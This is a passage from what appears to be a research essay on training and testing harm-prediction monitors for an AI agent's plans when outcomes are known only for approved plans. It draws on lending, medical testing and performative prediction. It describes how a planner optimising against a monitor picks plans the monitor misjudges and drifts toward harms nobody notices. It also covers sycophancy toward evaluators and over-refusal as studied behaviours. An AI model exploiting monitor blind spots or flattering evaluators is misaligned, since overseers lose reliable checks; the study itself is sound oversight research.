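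When this happened to the higher-risk group, the gap between the model's AUROCs for the two groups kept growing. The gap never exceeded 0.01 when it happened to the lower-risk group, even though doctors eventually missed almost all of that group's ill patients. Wrong labels did little damage when they were concentrated where the risk was low. In another simulation, where the same disease caused different symptoms in each group, the gap widened as the doctors' rule for testing matched one group's symptoms less well.

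Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, simulated two groups of patients, one with half the other's rate of illness but twice its chance of being tested. Doctors tested a quarter of all patients. Treating untested patients as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 when training only on tested patients. When they reversed the disparity so that the sicker group got more tests, treating untested patients as healthy preserved more of the correct ranking of patients, and there was less bias to remove.

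They also tested a gentler way of filling in the missing labels. A model trained on tested patients first estimates each untested patient's probability of illness. Those estimates become provisional labels, such as 0.3 instead of 0 or 1, and the model trains again on everyone. An extra term lowers the estimate for an untested patient if doctors usually test similar patients. The process repeats until the estimates settle.

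In that simulation, the method had a median AUROC of 0.787, well above the default. Leaving the untested out gave a slightly higher median but a much lower worst result, 0.623 compared with the method's 0.768. The method also had the better median when predicting sepsis from the real hospital records of 5,301 patients. About 90% of them had had the relevant test, so the researchers could treat the records as the truth and hide labels according to invented testing rules. The method reached 0.620, above training on tested patients alone and close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every true label.

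The simulations assume that doctors have no relevant information that the model lacks. When they do, leaving out untested patients can reverse a ranking, as Schubert and colleagues showed with heart attacks. The extra term also disappears for any kind of patient whom doctors never test. For the 300 dangerous-looking plans that the server agent's overseer always rejects, the method would therefore rely only on the first model's extrapolation.

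The default's practical effect depends on how far testing departs from need. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency-department visits by Black and White patients at two American hospitals, matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture. If the two groups were equally ill and doctors were equally good at choosing whom to test, recording untested patients as healthy would make serious infections look about 8% less common among Black patients than among White patients.

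The difference was reversed for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, which 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients received. These gaps are modest, and the study could not show that they made any model worse, because nobody knows the untested patients' true diagnoses. An overseer who rejects half the migrations but only a tenth of the equally dangerous clean-ups creates a much larger distortion.

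### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders have used filled-in labels for decades and call the practice *reject inference*. One simple and popular approach counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter, which is the same rule as labelling every rejected plan harmful.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test the rule properly because a lender in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. The training data held 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 rejected ones. These are the AUROCs on the randomly approved loans:

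| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 |
| Leave out | 0.798 |
| Label by comparing a model's score with a cutoff | 0.803 |
| Leave out, and reweight accepted applicants | 0.804 |
| Label only selected applicants | 0.817 |

Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter did worst of the ten methods in the study, even though most of those labels were probably right. Of the accepted applicants, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% of those approved at random. The lender had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if the groups are comparable, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

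This also shows a limit of the error condition. The lender rejected 31% of the applicants in the training data, while about half of all those applicants would have defaulted. A model that copied the lender's decisions would therefore have fitted the filled-in labels worse than one that predicted defaults perfectly. Filling in the labels still lowered AUROC by 0.13, because the best predictor of those labels combines the lender's decisions with actual default risk, even when copying the decisions alone would fit worse than predicting defaults.

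The method that labeled only selected applicants first discarded the rejected applicants who looked least like accepted ones, since a model trained on accepted loans would be guessing about them, and those who looked most like accepted ones, since they would add little. A simple model then labeled the cases it was most confident about, assigning more defaults than repayments, and a more powerful model trained on the enlarged set. The process stopped when estimated performance no longer improved. Discarding applicants at the start produced the largest part of the gain. Kozodoi and colleagues still call the potential of reject inference modest. In their simulations, the method recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by selective labels and helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants.

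A harm reporter could use the same approach for plans that resemble approved ones. It would help little with a plan to wipe the entire live database, because the first step would discard that plan.

Payment companies have a similar problem, because they don't learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that uses substitute labels for blocked payments to decide which narrow group of them to release. Compared with a fixed model, it caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud with substitute labels and 15.0 points more with true ones. The substitute labels were good enough to pick the right group, though they may have been wrong about individual payments.

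*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a benefit from reject inference. It compared two fraud detectors when each caught about 80% of fraud by value. Of the money flagged by the detector that used reject inference, 55% was fraudulent, compared with 50% for the detector trained only on labeled payments. The advantage held across the range in which the company would run the detectors, but not outside it.

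Other results are less encouraging. *Reject Inference Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2025) describes reject inference as good practice with moderate gains, but warns that it could amplify unfairness if a protected group is overrepresented among the rejected. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of real positives that a model detects, collapses. A harm reporter with this pattern would score higher on accuracy while missing more harm.

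The same paper reanalyzes data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. If the bank had counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter, 97% of the defaults in its training data would have been applicants it had rejected. The paper also examines a more careful statistical correction and concludes that the data do not determine what that correction should be. A developer with no independent evidence about rejected plans would be more honest to give a range for their harm rate than to label each one.

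## What happens when the reporter helps decide which plans run?

A team with a working harm reporter will want to use it to block plans. The reporter's scores then determine which plans run, those plans produce new outcome labels, and the labels train the next version of the reporter. A false alarm can last indefinitely, because the plans that would disprove it never run. A missed danger usually gets corrected if somebody notices the damage.

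### Why false alarms last

Suppose the server team blocks every plan that scores above 20%, and the reporter is wrong by 25 percentage points about two kinds of plan:

| Kind of plan | True harm rate | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index rebuild | 5% | 30% | Never runs, so the score stays at 30% |
| Storage move | 30% | 5% | Runs, so the score rises until the reporter blocks it |

If the 5% score for storage moves comes from 1 loss in 20 runs, another 30 runs will produce about 9 more losses. That makes 10 in 50, or 20%. The next loss pushes the score over the cutoff, so the score does get corrected, but only after about ten more data losses.

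The 30% for index rebuilds could come from 3 losses in the first 10 runs. At a true rate of 5%, luck that bad happens about 1% of the time. An agent with 200 such kinds of plan would therefore lose about two of them by chance, and no later run could restore them. (This assumes that the reporter scores each kind separately. One that generalizes well might learn from similar plans that rebuilds are safe.)

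*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry for a bank that learns about repayment only when it lends. It calls false rejections "self-fulfilling" and false acceptances "self-correcting". *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that in a simple version of the problem, the bank's optimal policy is to lend leniently at first and tighten its standard as repayments come in. But a lenient harm reporter lets more data losses through.

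The overseer's preferences can also cause false alarms. When the server team labeled rejected plans harmful by default, database migrations scored 0.55 because the overseer disliked them, although only 10% of them cause harm. If the reporter replaces the overseer and blocks plans that score above 0.20, it will block every migration, so the overseer's dislike will still affect which plans run. The team could fix this by retraining on the outcomes of migrations the overseer approved, unless it keeps only recent data, which would no longer include them.

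Default labels make the loop worse if the team keeps using them. Suppose the reporter blocks 100 index rebuilds and the team records them all as harmful. With the original 3 losses in 10 runs, that makes 103 "harmful" rebuilds out of 110, so the score rises from 30% to 94% although the team has observed no new outcomes. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same practice in fraud detection, where the positive examples for each new model are the frauds that earlier models missed plus everything those models blocked.

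The loop does correct the opposite error, such as the 2% harm rate that the reporter learned from 200 deletions with tested backups. If the reporter replaces the overseer, deletions without backups start to run. The reporter's predicted harm rate reaches 20% after about 176 more deletions, of which about 71 destroy data.

Standard tests can miss a lasting false alarm when they use only the data a system has collected. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose first data set left out every good borrower from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The lender retrained repeatedly and never approved anyone from the group. On the data it collected, its final AUROC was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a lender that started with representative data. On an unbiased sample of applicants, its AUROC was only 0.660, compared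 with 0.756 for the other lender. In another simulation, a one-time change to the approval standard in the first round permanently shut the group out.

### Retraining on data the model helped to produce

A model's predictions can also change the cases it meets later. Borrowers adjust their finances to suit a credit model, and a planner may stop proposing plans that the harm reporter scores badly. The study of such effects is called *performative prediction*, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Write J(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on the cases that arise while model φ is in use. *Repeated retraining* then picks, in each round, the model that would have done best on the latest cases:

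θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes J(θₜ, θ)

A model is *stable* if it is the best model for the cases its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model need not be the best one overall. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how steeply the loss rises away from the best model. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed factor, such as one half.

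That proof assumes that the trainer learns the outcome of every case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show what can happen when it learns the outcomes of accepted cases only. Their Proposition 3.1 says that a single round of retraining can then land as far from the right model as the set of allowed models permits, even if the population never reacts at all. The proof is a small example:

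1. A bank has two types of applicant. Type x = 1 makes up 10% and type x = −1 makes up 90%. Every applicant would repay.
2. The bank's model has one weight, θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum B. It predicts that an applicant will repay with probability σ(θx), and the bank lends if θx is at least 0.
3. If the bank knew all the outcomes, its average log loss would be 0.9 · ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · ln(1 + e^−θ). This rises with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. The model then predicts 50% for everybody, and everybody gets a loan.
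4. If θ starts even slightly above 0, applicants with x = −1 have a negative score and get no loan. The bank sees only applicants with x = 1, who all repay.
5. The loss on those applicants is ln(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ grows. Retraining therefore chooses θ = B.

With B = 5, the bank now predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for one type and 0.7% for the other, although both always repay. It turns away 90% of its good customers, and further retraining changes nothing.

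The problem arises because the bank has no outcomes at all for the rejected type, and its model can't lower one type's score without raising the other's. Adding a constant term and a small penalty on large weights would fix the problem for this bank, because the model would then score the rejected type high enough to get loans. The proposition proves that the worst case is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

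### Training against the worst plausible outcome

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the rejected cases without pretending to know their outcomes. Suppose the trainer knows only that a rejected case has a positive outcome with a probability q somewhere between l and u. The model's expected loss on that case is a straight line in q, so it is greatest at one end of the range. Write loss(l) and loss(u) for the expected losses at the two ends. The *worst-case loss* is

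ln(e^loss(l) + e^loss(u))

which is a smooth stand-in for the larger of the two and always slightly exceeds it. Accepted cases keep their ordinary loss.

In the bank example, the worst-case loss gives θ ≈ 0.1 instead of 5, even with the uninformative range from 0 to 100%, so the model is almost right. The bank still rejects 90% of applicants because their score is just below the cutoff. If it could assume that at least 12% of them would repay, θ would drop to exactly 0 and everyone would get a loan. A harm reporter with a 20% cutoff has less margin for error, because without information the worst-case loss pulls its score for a rejected plan toward 0.5, which keeps the plan blocked.

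We can get useful ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar outcome rates. For example, if an approved kind of plan causes harm 10% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 5 percentage points per unit of distance in X, then a rejected kind two units away causes harm between 0% and 20% of the time. As the gate approves more varied plans, the ranges can only get narrower.

Let κ be the largest gap, in any one round, between the model trained this way and the model that full labels would have produced. If full-label retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor η each round, then worst-case training eventually stays within κ/(1 − η) of it, or 2κ when η = 0.5. The gap κ shrinks when the gate rejects fewer cases or the ranges are narrower. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the models stay near the stable model, but not that they converge.

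The guarantee requires ranges that contain the true harm rates and a loss with a single, well-defined minimum. A linear probe with a weight penalty can meet the loss condition, but a deep network generally can't. The guarantee also requires approval to depend only on the model's score. If a human overseer also rejects plans based on private information, the harm rates among approved plans are wrong, and so are the ranges built from them. How fast the harm rate changes among rejected plans can't be estimated from approved ones, so that number must come from an expert or from approving some plans at random.

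To test the method, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending to 100,000 applicants, based on American credit scores. Applicants' scores rose or fell in response to the lender's model. Among the methods compared, worst-case training ended nearest to the stable model, and its loss was close to that of a model with access to every outcome. Pooling accepted applicants from three rounds did almost no better than using one round, so more data selected in the same way did not make up for the missing outcomes.

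The main test used the true limit on how fast repayment rates change. When the researchers estimated this limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, their estimate was almost twice the true value. The distance to the stable model grew from 0.212 to 0.363, but the loss rose by only 0.001. In simulations where applicants reacted more strongly, the provisional-label method that Chang and Wiens developed for untested patients also matched the full-label loss, although it ended further from the stable model. Getting close to the stable model may therefore matter less in practice than the theorems suggest.

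### The planner finds the reporter's mistakes

Unlike a lending model, which scores whoever applies, a harm reporter scores plans that a planner chose from many candidates. If the planner prefers low harm scores, it will tend to choose plans whose harm the reporter underestimates.

Suppose the server agent has 1,000 candidate plans for one job. Of these, 900 are harmless and score 0.05, 90 are harmful and score 0.90, and 10 are harmful but score 0.01 because the reporter fails to detect the danger. The reporter's AUROC on these candidates is a respectable 0.90. A planner choosing at random would pick one of the ten undetected harmful plans 1% of the time, but one choosing the lowest score would always pick one of them.

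The overseer might recognize eight of the ten plans as dangerous. But if the planner proposes the plan with the next-lowest score after each rejection, it soon reaches one of the two that fool both the reporter and the overseer, and that plan runs.

Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*, because the best-looking of many noisy estimates is usually too favorable. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planning with world models. If prediction errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have typical size s, and the N candidates are about equally good, the chosen candidate looks better than it is by roughly s · √(2 ln N). That is about 3.7 times the typical error for 1,000 candidates and 4.3 times for 9,000.

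A harm reporter can also fail when the planner doesn't use its score. If the planner finds a plan whose results the world model predicts wrongly, the reporter's input is false. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often search leads to such plans. They used a common planner that samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, and samples new ones near them. On a task of moving through a door between two rooms, the predicted results kept improving as the search continued, but the plan reached its goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

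The model's predictions gave little sign of which plans would fail. The predicted distance from the goal separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.51 on that task and 0.55 on one with a robot arm. The best of several tests for unfamiliar predictions reached only 0.63. In nearly all the failing plans, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real one. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that this can happen even in a model that tests well, because the search concentrates on errors that are rare in ordinary data and so hardly affect the model's average accuracy.

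Jia and colleagues found that, on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner's cost distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when they computed it from the state the robot actually reached, but only 0.54 when they computed it from the predicted state. A harm probe could similarly be accurate on real states and close to useless on the predictions for plans that a search has selected.

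Search doesn't always have this effect. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. In two of the four groups of tasks that Jia and colleagues studied, most failures occurred because the planner never tried a good plan, so more search could help. These experiments measure failure to reach a goal, not harm.

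### When fresh labels help

If the plans that exploit a reporter's mistakes run and people notice the damage, the next round of training gets the examples it needs. The closest test of this is in chatbot training, where a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this four times, collecting new preferences on the latest chatbot's answers each time. They used a much larger model instead of people to judge the answers.

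After one round, heavy optimization drove the chatbot's true score below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive, though a small gap remained between it and the reward model's score. Most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the data from every round worked best. Restarting the chatbot from its original version each round also helped, because versions that had learned to exploit the reward model were hard to repair. For a harm reporter, this suggests keeping old outcomes and resetting any planner that has been trained against the reporter.

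Fresh data can fail to help even when the labels are perfect. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues used a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent. They ran its plans in a simulator, recorded the outcomes, and retrained the world model on them. Success rose from 68% to 88% on one task but stayed at 76% and 80% on the other two. Training on small disturbances chosen to cause the largest prediction errors raised success on all three tasks, to 98%, 92% and 96%. They conclude that wider data coverage alone is not enough for this kind of planner.

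Both experiments had true labels for everything the planner or chatbot produced, but a harm reporter doesn't have these. Storage moves cause harm 30% of the time, so their learned score rises above the 20% cutoff only if people notice more than two-thirds of the losses. For a kind of plan that always destroys data, people must notice more than one loss in five for the score to pass the cutoff. In either case, the plans keep running if people notice a smaller share.

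The planner makes this worse over several rounds. Suppose two plans fool both the reporter and the overseer, but one causes a loss that customers report and the other causes a loss that nobody discovers. After the first plan has run a few times, retraining raises its harm score, and the planner switches entirely to the second. Recorded losses fall to zero, so the team reasonably concludes that the reporter has improved.

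### Do automatic filters inherit earlier verdicts?

The overseer may be part of the loop too. If it is a language model that can look up earlier decisions, an old verdict can influence new ones without any retraining. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests such as refunds and insurance claims. A model saw a written policy, a request and three similar past cases. The researchers changed only the recorded decisions on the past cases. They chose requests that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved on some tries and denied on others.

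When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals substantially:

| Model | Invented policies | Real policies, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +54 points | +42 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +31 points | +33 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +31 points | not tested |

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek saw past cases without their decisions, it approved the request 26 points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside stronger cases.

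Recorded decisions had much less influence outside these conditions. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell to 9 points and missed the researchers' criterion for a positive result. The effect was 4 points, narrowly missing the criterion, when most requests were not close calls and the past cases again came from a different request. A test on cases that simple arithmetic could settle was inconclusive. When DeepSeek decided three clear cases earlier in the same conversation, Yao and colleagues detected no reliable difference between three approvals and three denials.

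An automatic filter that looks up near-identical past plans could therefore repeat earlier verdicts on close calls. A software agent that proposes the same clean-up every week would produce such plans. The study did not involve agents' plans. If the same mechanism applies to them, it would reinforce false alarms in particular, because a rejected plan never runs, so its record contains no outcome that could contradict the verdict.

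Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each past case again before showing it to the filter. They deliberately reversed a quarter of the stored decisions and aimed for this check to cut the resulting shift by at least 70%. The estimated cuts were 31% to 50%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. A later analysis, which counted only shifts in the direction of the reversed decisions, suggested that the check removed most of their influence but added new errors.

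## How can one test whether a reporter tracks approval or consequences?

Suppose the server team has somehow learned the outcomes of both its approved and rejected plans, and wants to know whether its harm reporter has learned the overseer's opinions. A tempting test is to compare plans with the same outcome and check whether the reporter's harm scores correlate with the overseer's verdicts. Among plans that turned out harmless, a reporter that tracks consequences should presumably give the rejected ones no higher scores than the approved ones.

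Even a perfect reporter fails this test. For example, there might be 1,000 plans of two kinds, where X shows which kind a plan is and nothing else relevant to harm. Within each kind, the overseer rejects harmful and harmless plans equally often.

| | Plans | Would cause harm | Rejected | Harmless and rejected | Harmless and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 500 | 10% | 10% | 45 | 405 |
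| Higher risk | 500 | 50% | 80% | 200 | 50 |

A perfectly calibrated reporter scores the two kinds of plan 0.10 and 0.50. Its average score is 0.43 on the 245 harmless plans that the overseer rejected and 0.14 on the 455 harmless plans that the overseer approved, even if it was never trained on the overseer's verdicts. The averages differ because the reporter and the overseer rely on the same evidence. The reporter also has to score a plan before anyone knows how it turns out, so 0.50 is still the right score for a risky plan that ends well.

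A reporter that copied the overseer would output the rejection rates, 0.10 and 0.80, so its scores would average 0.67 and 0.18 on the same two groups. Both kinds of reporter therefore show a gap, and both would still show one in a regression of scores on verdicts that controls for outcomes. To judge whether the gap is too large, the team would need the true risk of each kind of plan, and it could then compare the scores with those risks directly.

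Better tests change a plan's appearance, its consequences or its overseer one at a time, or compare the reporter's scores with harm rates. Nobody appears to have run these tests on a harm reporter trained on an agent's approved plans, so the experimental evidence comes from related problems. The predicted results for each test follow from the definitions and some arithmetic.

### Paired plans

The most direct method is to edit a plan so that its appearance changes but its consequences don't, or the reverse. The tester runs both versions on a copy of the servers to confirm what they do, shows both to the overseer to see whether the verdict changes, and compares the reporter's two scores. For the server agent, these pairs would tell the three kinds of reporter apart:

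| Pair | Consequence reporter | Verdict reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the same scratch copies with a script named "tidy-scratch" or "purge-production" | same score | higher for "purge-production" | same score |
| Run the same clean-up where a link that the overseer overlooks leads to scratch storage or to live storage | higher for live storage | same score | higher for live storage |
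| Lose files that customers open daily, or files that nobody opens, through the same overlooked link | high for both | low for both | high, then low |

Without the third pair, a consequence reporter and an evaluation simulator would get identical results.

Pairs avoid the flaw in the correlation test only if X determines what the plan will do. A script named "purge-production" is more likely to purge production, so if the world model can't tell which files the script touches, a well-calibrated reporter should give it a higher score. The tester can check for this problem by reading the predicted end states with a separate probe. If the world model predicts different results for two versions that do the same thing, the error is in the prediction, and the reporter may be reading that prediction correctly.

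Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used edits of this kind to test probes for harmful requests. They trained the probes on language models' internal states for harmful and ordinary prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly, but classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded a sample of the harmless versions without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

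The probes responded to sentence form more than to content. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in a standard set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. But their training included no overseer verdicts. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and could be told apart by style alone.

A score that changes with appearance therefore rules out a pure consequence reporter, but it doesn't show that the reporter learned its habit from the overseer. To test that, one needs pairs in which the wording changes but the overseer's verdict doesn't. On those pairs, a wording detector's score should change and a verdict reporter's score should not.

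A test should also include every combination of appearance and consequences. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, built 150 groups of four requests this way. Each request in a group combined an alarming or a mild background sentence with a harmful or a harmless question. They gave the 600 requests to 12 open language models and recorded which ones the models refused.

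On the mismatched requests, Llama-3-8B refused 65% of the harmless questions with alarming backgrounds and answered 18% of the harmful questions with mild ones. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem, refusing 5% of the harmless questions and answering 78% of the harmful ones. The DeepSeek model would have scored extremely well on a test containing only harmless requests that sound alarming, because it rarely refused anything.

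All 12 models refused the harmful requests with mild backgrounds more often than the harmless ones with alarming backgrounds, by 8 to 42 percentage points. Consequences thus had more influence than wording, though not nearly enough. The error rates are high, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on wording and too little on consequences. The edits also don't perfectly separate the two, because the background sentence can describe what the person asking intends, and a stated intention is some evidence about consequences.

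### Changing the overseer

Another approach leaves the plans alone and changes who approves them. The team collects outcome labels under two overseers, one stricter than the other, from the same stream of proposals. It trains one reporter on each set of labels and has both reporters score a fixed list of plans. Three cases from the server example show what could happen:

| Training | Score under the laxer overseer | Score under the stricter overseer | True harm rate |
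|---|---|---|---|
| Migrations, outcome labels only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Migrations, rejected plans labeled harmful | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Deletions, where only the overseer knows about backups | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The laxer overseer approves 90% of migrations, and the stricter one approves 50%. The stricter overseer approves deletions only when there is a tested backup. The laxer one approves those too, plus half of the other deletions, chosen at random.

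A consequence reporter's scores stay the same, while a verdict reporter's scores rise with the rejection rate. If the overseer's private knowledge has distorted the scores, they fall, as with the deletions. The direction of the change therefore separates imitation from distortion caused by selection, though a reporter subject to both could show no change.

An evaluation simulator's scores also don't change unless the evaluators change. To detect one, the team has to replace the people or programs that record outcomes, for example by comparing every file with a backup instead of waiting for complaints. If retraining on the new labels raises the scores of plans that lose unopened files, the earlier reporter had learned to predict what the earlier evaluators would notice.

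The test can raise false alarms. If a laxer overseer approves dangerous-looking plans, the reporter sees outcomes for such plans for the first time, and its score for them may correctly rise from 0.01 to 0.60. The fixed list should therefore contain only kinds of plan that both overseers sometimes approve. The training sets should be the same size, and the team should train several reporters per overseer to measure how much scores vary by chance. The test also can't detect the influence of standards that the two overseers share. If both insist on backups, for example, swapping one for the other won't show whether the reporter's scores for plans without backups track approval or consequences.

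Retraining can also change the test results by itself. Jayabahu measured this in the experiment where a language model tells the truth to allies and lies to rivals. When Jayabahu refitted a probe for each of 14 differently worded instructions, its AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under a reference instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. Between instructions that led the model to deceive rivals about equally often, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335 and the frozen probe's by 0.025, so most of the apparent effect of the instructions came from refitting.

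A team that swaps overseers should therefore score the fixed plans with both one frozen reporter and the retrained ones. If the world model has also changed, a shift in the frozen reporter's scores must come from X. A shift that appears only in the retrained reporters comes from retraining. The frozen reporter isn't necessarily more accurate, since frozen probes can also fail when the task changes.

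### Naming a different evaluator

Freezing also permits an easier swap. If the reporter's input names who will review the plan and who will check the results, the tester can change only those names. A consequence reporter's score should stay the same, provided the reviewer doesn't intervene while the plan runs. A verdict reporter's score should depend on who is named as the reviewer, and an evaluation simulator's score should depend on who is named to check the results.

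Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained models to respond to such names on purpose. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, a number s that the prompt described:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
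|---|---|---|
| The user's answer is right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| The user's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

An evaluator with suggestibility s above 1 rewards the model more for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. For the test, the researchers specified an evaluator with no suggestibility, which the model had never seen.

| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
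|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs. When the descriptions were correct, only six runs learned to use them, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

By the naming test, the successful models track the evaluator, as Harris and colleagues intended. Their replies change with the evaluator named in the prompt, even though the sum and the user's answer stay the same. The other two groups barely responded to the description of the evaluator, yet they wrongly agreed with users at a high rate whichever evaluator was named. So a score that doesn't change with the evaluator's name is no evidence that the reporter tracks the truth. The reporter may have learned one evaluator's habits and be applying them everywhere.

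The same method could help train a harm reporter. The team would record how evaluators checked each outcome, such as "waited for complaints" or "compared every file", and then request scores under the most thorough check. This would be harder than the arithmetic experiment suggests, because evaluators with s below 1 already rewarded honesty in that experiment's training. Predicting the scores of an evaluator who notices harms that nobody in training noticed would require much more extrapolation.

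In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues found a second limit: describing the bias in the training prompts repaired only part of the damage from the biased data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles that all leaned one way or the other, with the slant stated in each prompt, and then asked for unbiased writing. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions and 82.0% for the original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles. They treat the sizes of these effects as rough because the grader and the model that wrote the training articles came from the same family.

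### Calibration by what worried the overseer

A team can get some evidence without editing plans or changing overseers. Before each approved plan runs, the overseer writes down any concern about it, such as "touches the live schema" or "can't be undone". The team later groups the approved plans by concern and compares the reporter's average score for each group with the share of plans in that group that caused harm.

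Take the reporter that learned from rejected plans labeled harmful by default, and suppose 200 plans of each kind have run:

| Kind of plan | Overseer's attitude | Average score | Harms predicted in 200 plans | Harms observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log clean-up | rarely worried | 0.19 | 38 | 20 |
| Database migration | often worried | 0.55 | 110 | 20 |
| Permission change | rarely worried | 0.28 | 56 | 40 |

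Chance would move the observed number of harmful migrations by only about 8 either way, so 110 is too high for chance to explain, and the excess is largest where the overseer worries most. A pure verdict reporter, which outputs rejection rates, would score the three kinds 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10. A consequence reporter's predictions would match the observed harms in every group. An evaluation simulator's predictions would match the recorded harms but be lower than the number a thorough audit finds.

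This comparison succeeds where the correlation test failed because it compares outcomes among plans with the same score, rather than scores among plans with the same outcome. Plans that a calibrated reporter scores 0.50 should cause harm half the time regardless of what the overseer thought of them, unless the overseer knew something that X lacks.

That exception can reveal information missing from the reporter's input. When the laxer overseer approves 200 deletions with backups and 400 without, 204 of the 600 cause harm and the reporter scores them all 0.34. If the overseer noted "no backup" on the 400, the team will find that half of those caused harm, compared with 2% of the others. The plans that worried the overseer caused harm more often than their scores predicted, the opposite of what happened with migrations. The overseer's note helps predict harm, so the team should add that information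 to the reporter's input.

Calibration among approved plans reveals nothing about plans that the overseer never approves, such as deletions without backups under the stricter overseer.

### Cases where the verdict was wrong

A verdict reporter and a consequence reporter disagree most on harmful plans that the overseer approved and harmless plans that the overseer rejected. The tester can pool these two groups and calculate how often the reporter rates a harmful plan as more harmful than a harmless one. A consequence reporter scores close to 1 and a verdict reporter scores 0. An evaluation simulator also scores close to 1 if people would notice the harms, but about 0.5 if they wouldn't. Ordinary monitoring supplies the harmful approved plans, but finding the harmless rejected ones requires outcomes for rejected plans.

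A reporter could pass the test by contradicting the overseer. In the running example, the reporter that reads only the link into live storage ranks all 70 harmful approved plans above all 120 harmless rejected ones. It gets a perfect score but misses the 180 obvious harms. The tester should therefore also compare harmful rejected plans with harmless approved ones. The link reporter scores 0.5 on this second comparison because it gives both groups the same low score.

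Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran this kind of test on language models, using the model's opinion of its own answer in place of an overseer's verdict. Four models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct, and kept only confident replies. For each model and subject, this left between 249 and 2,146 cases in which the model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one.

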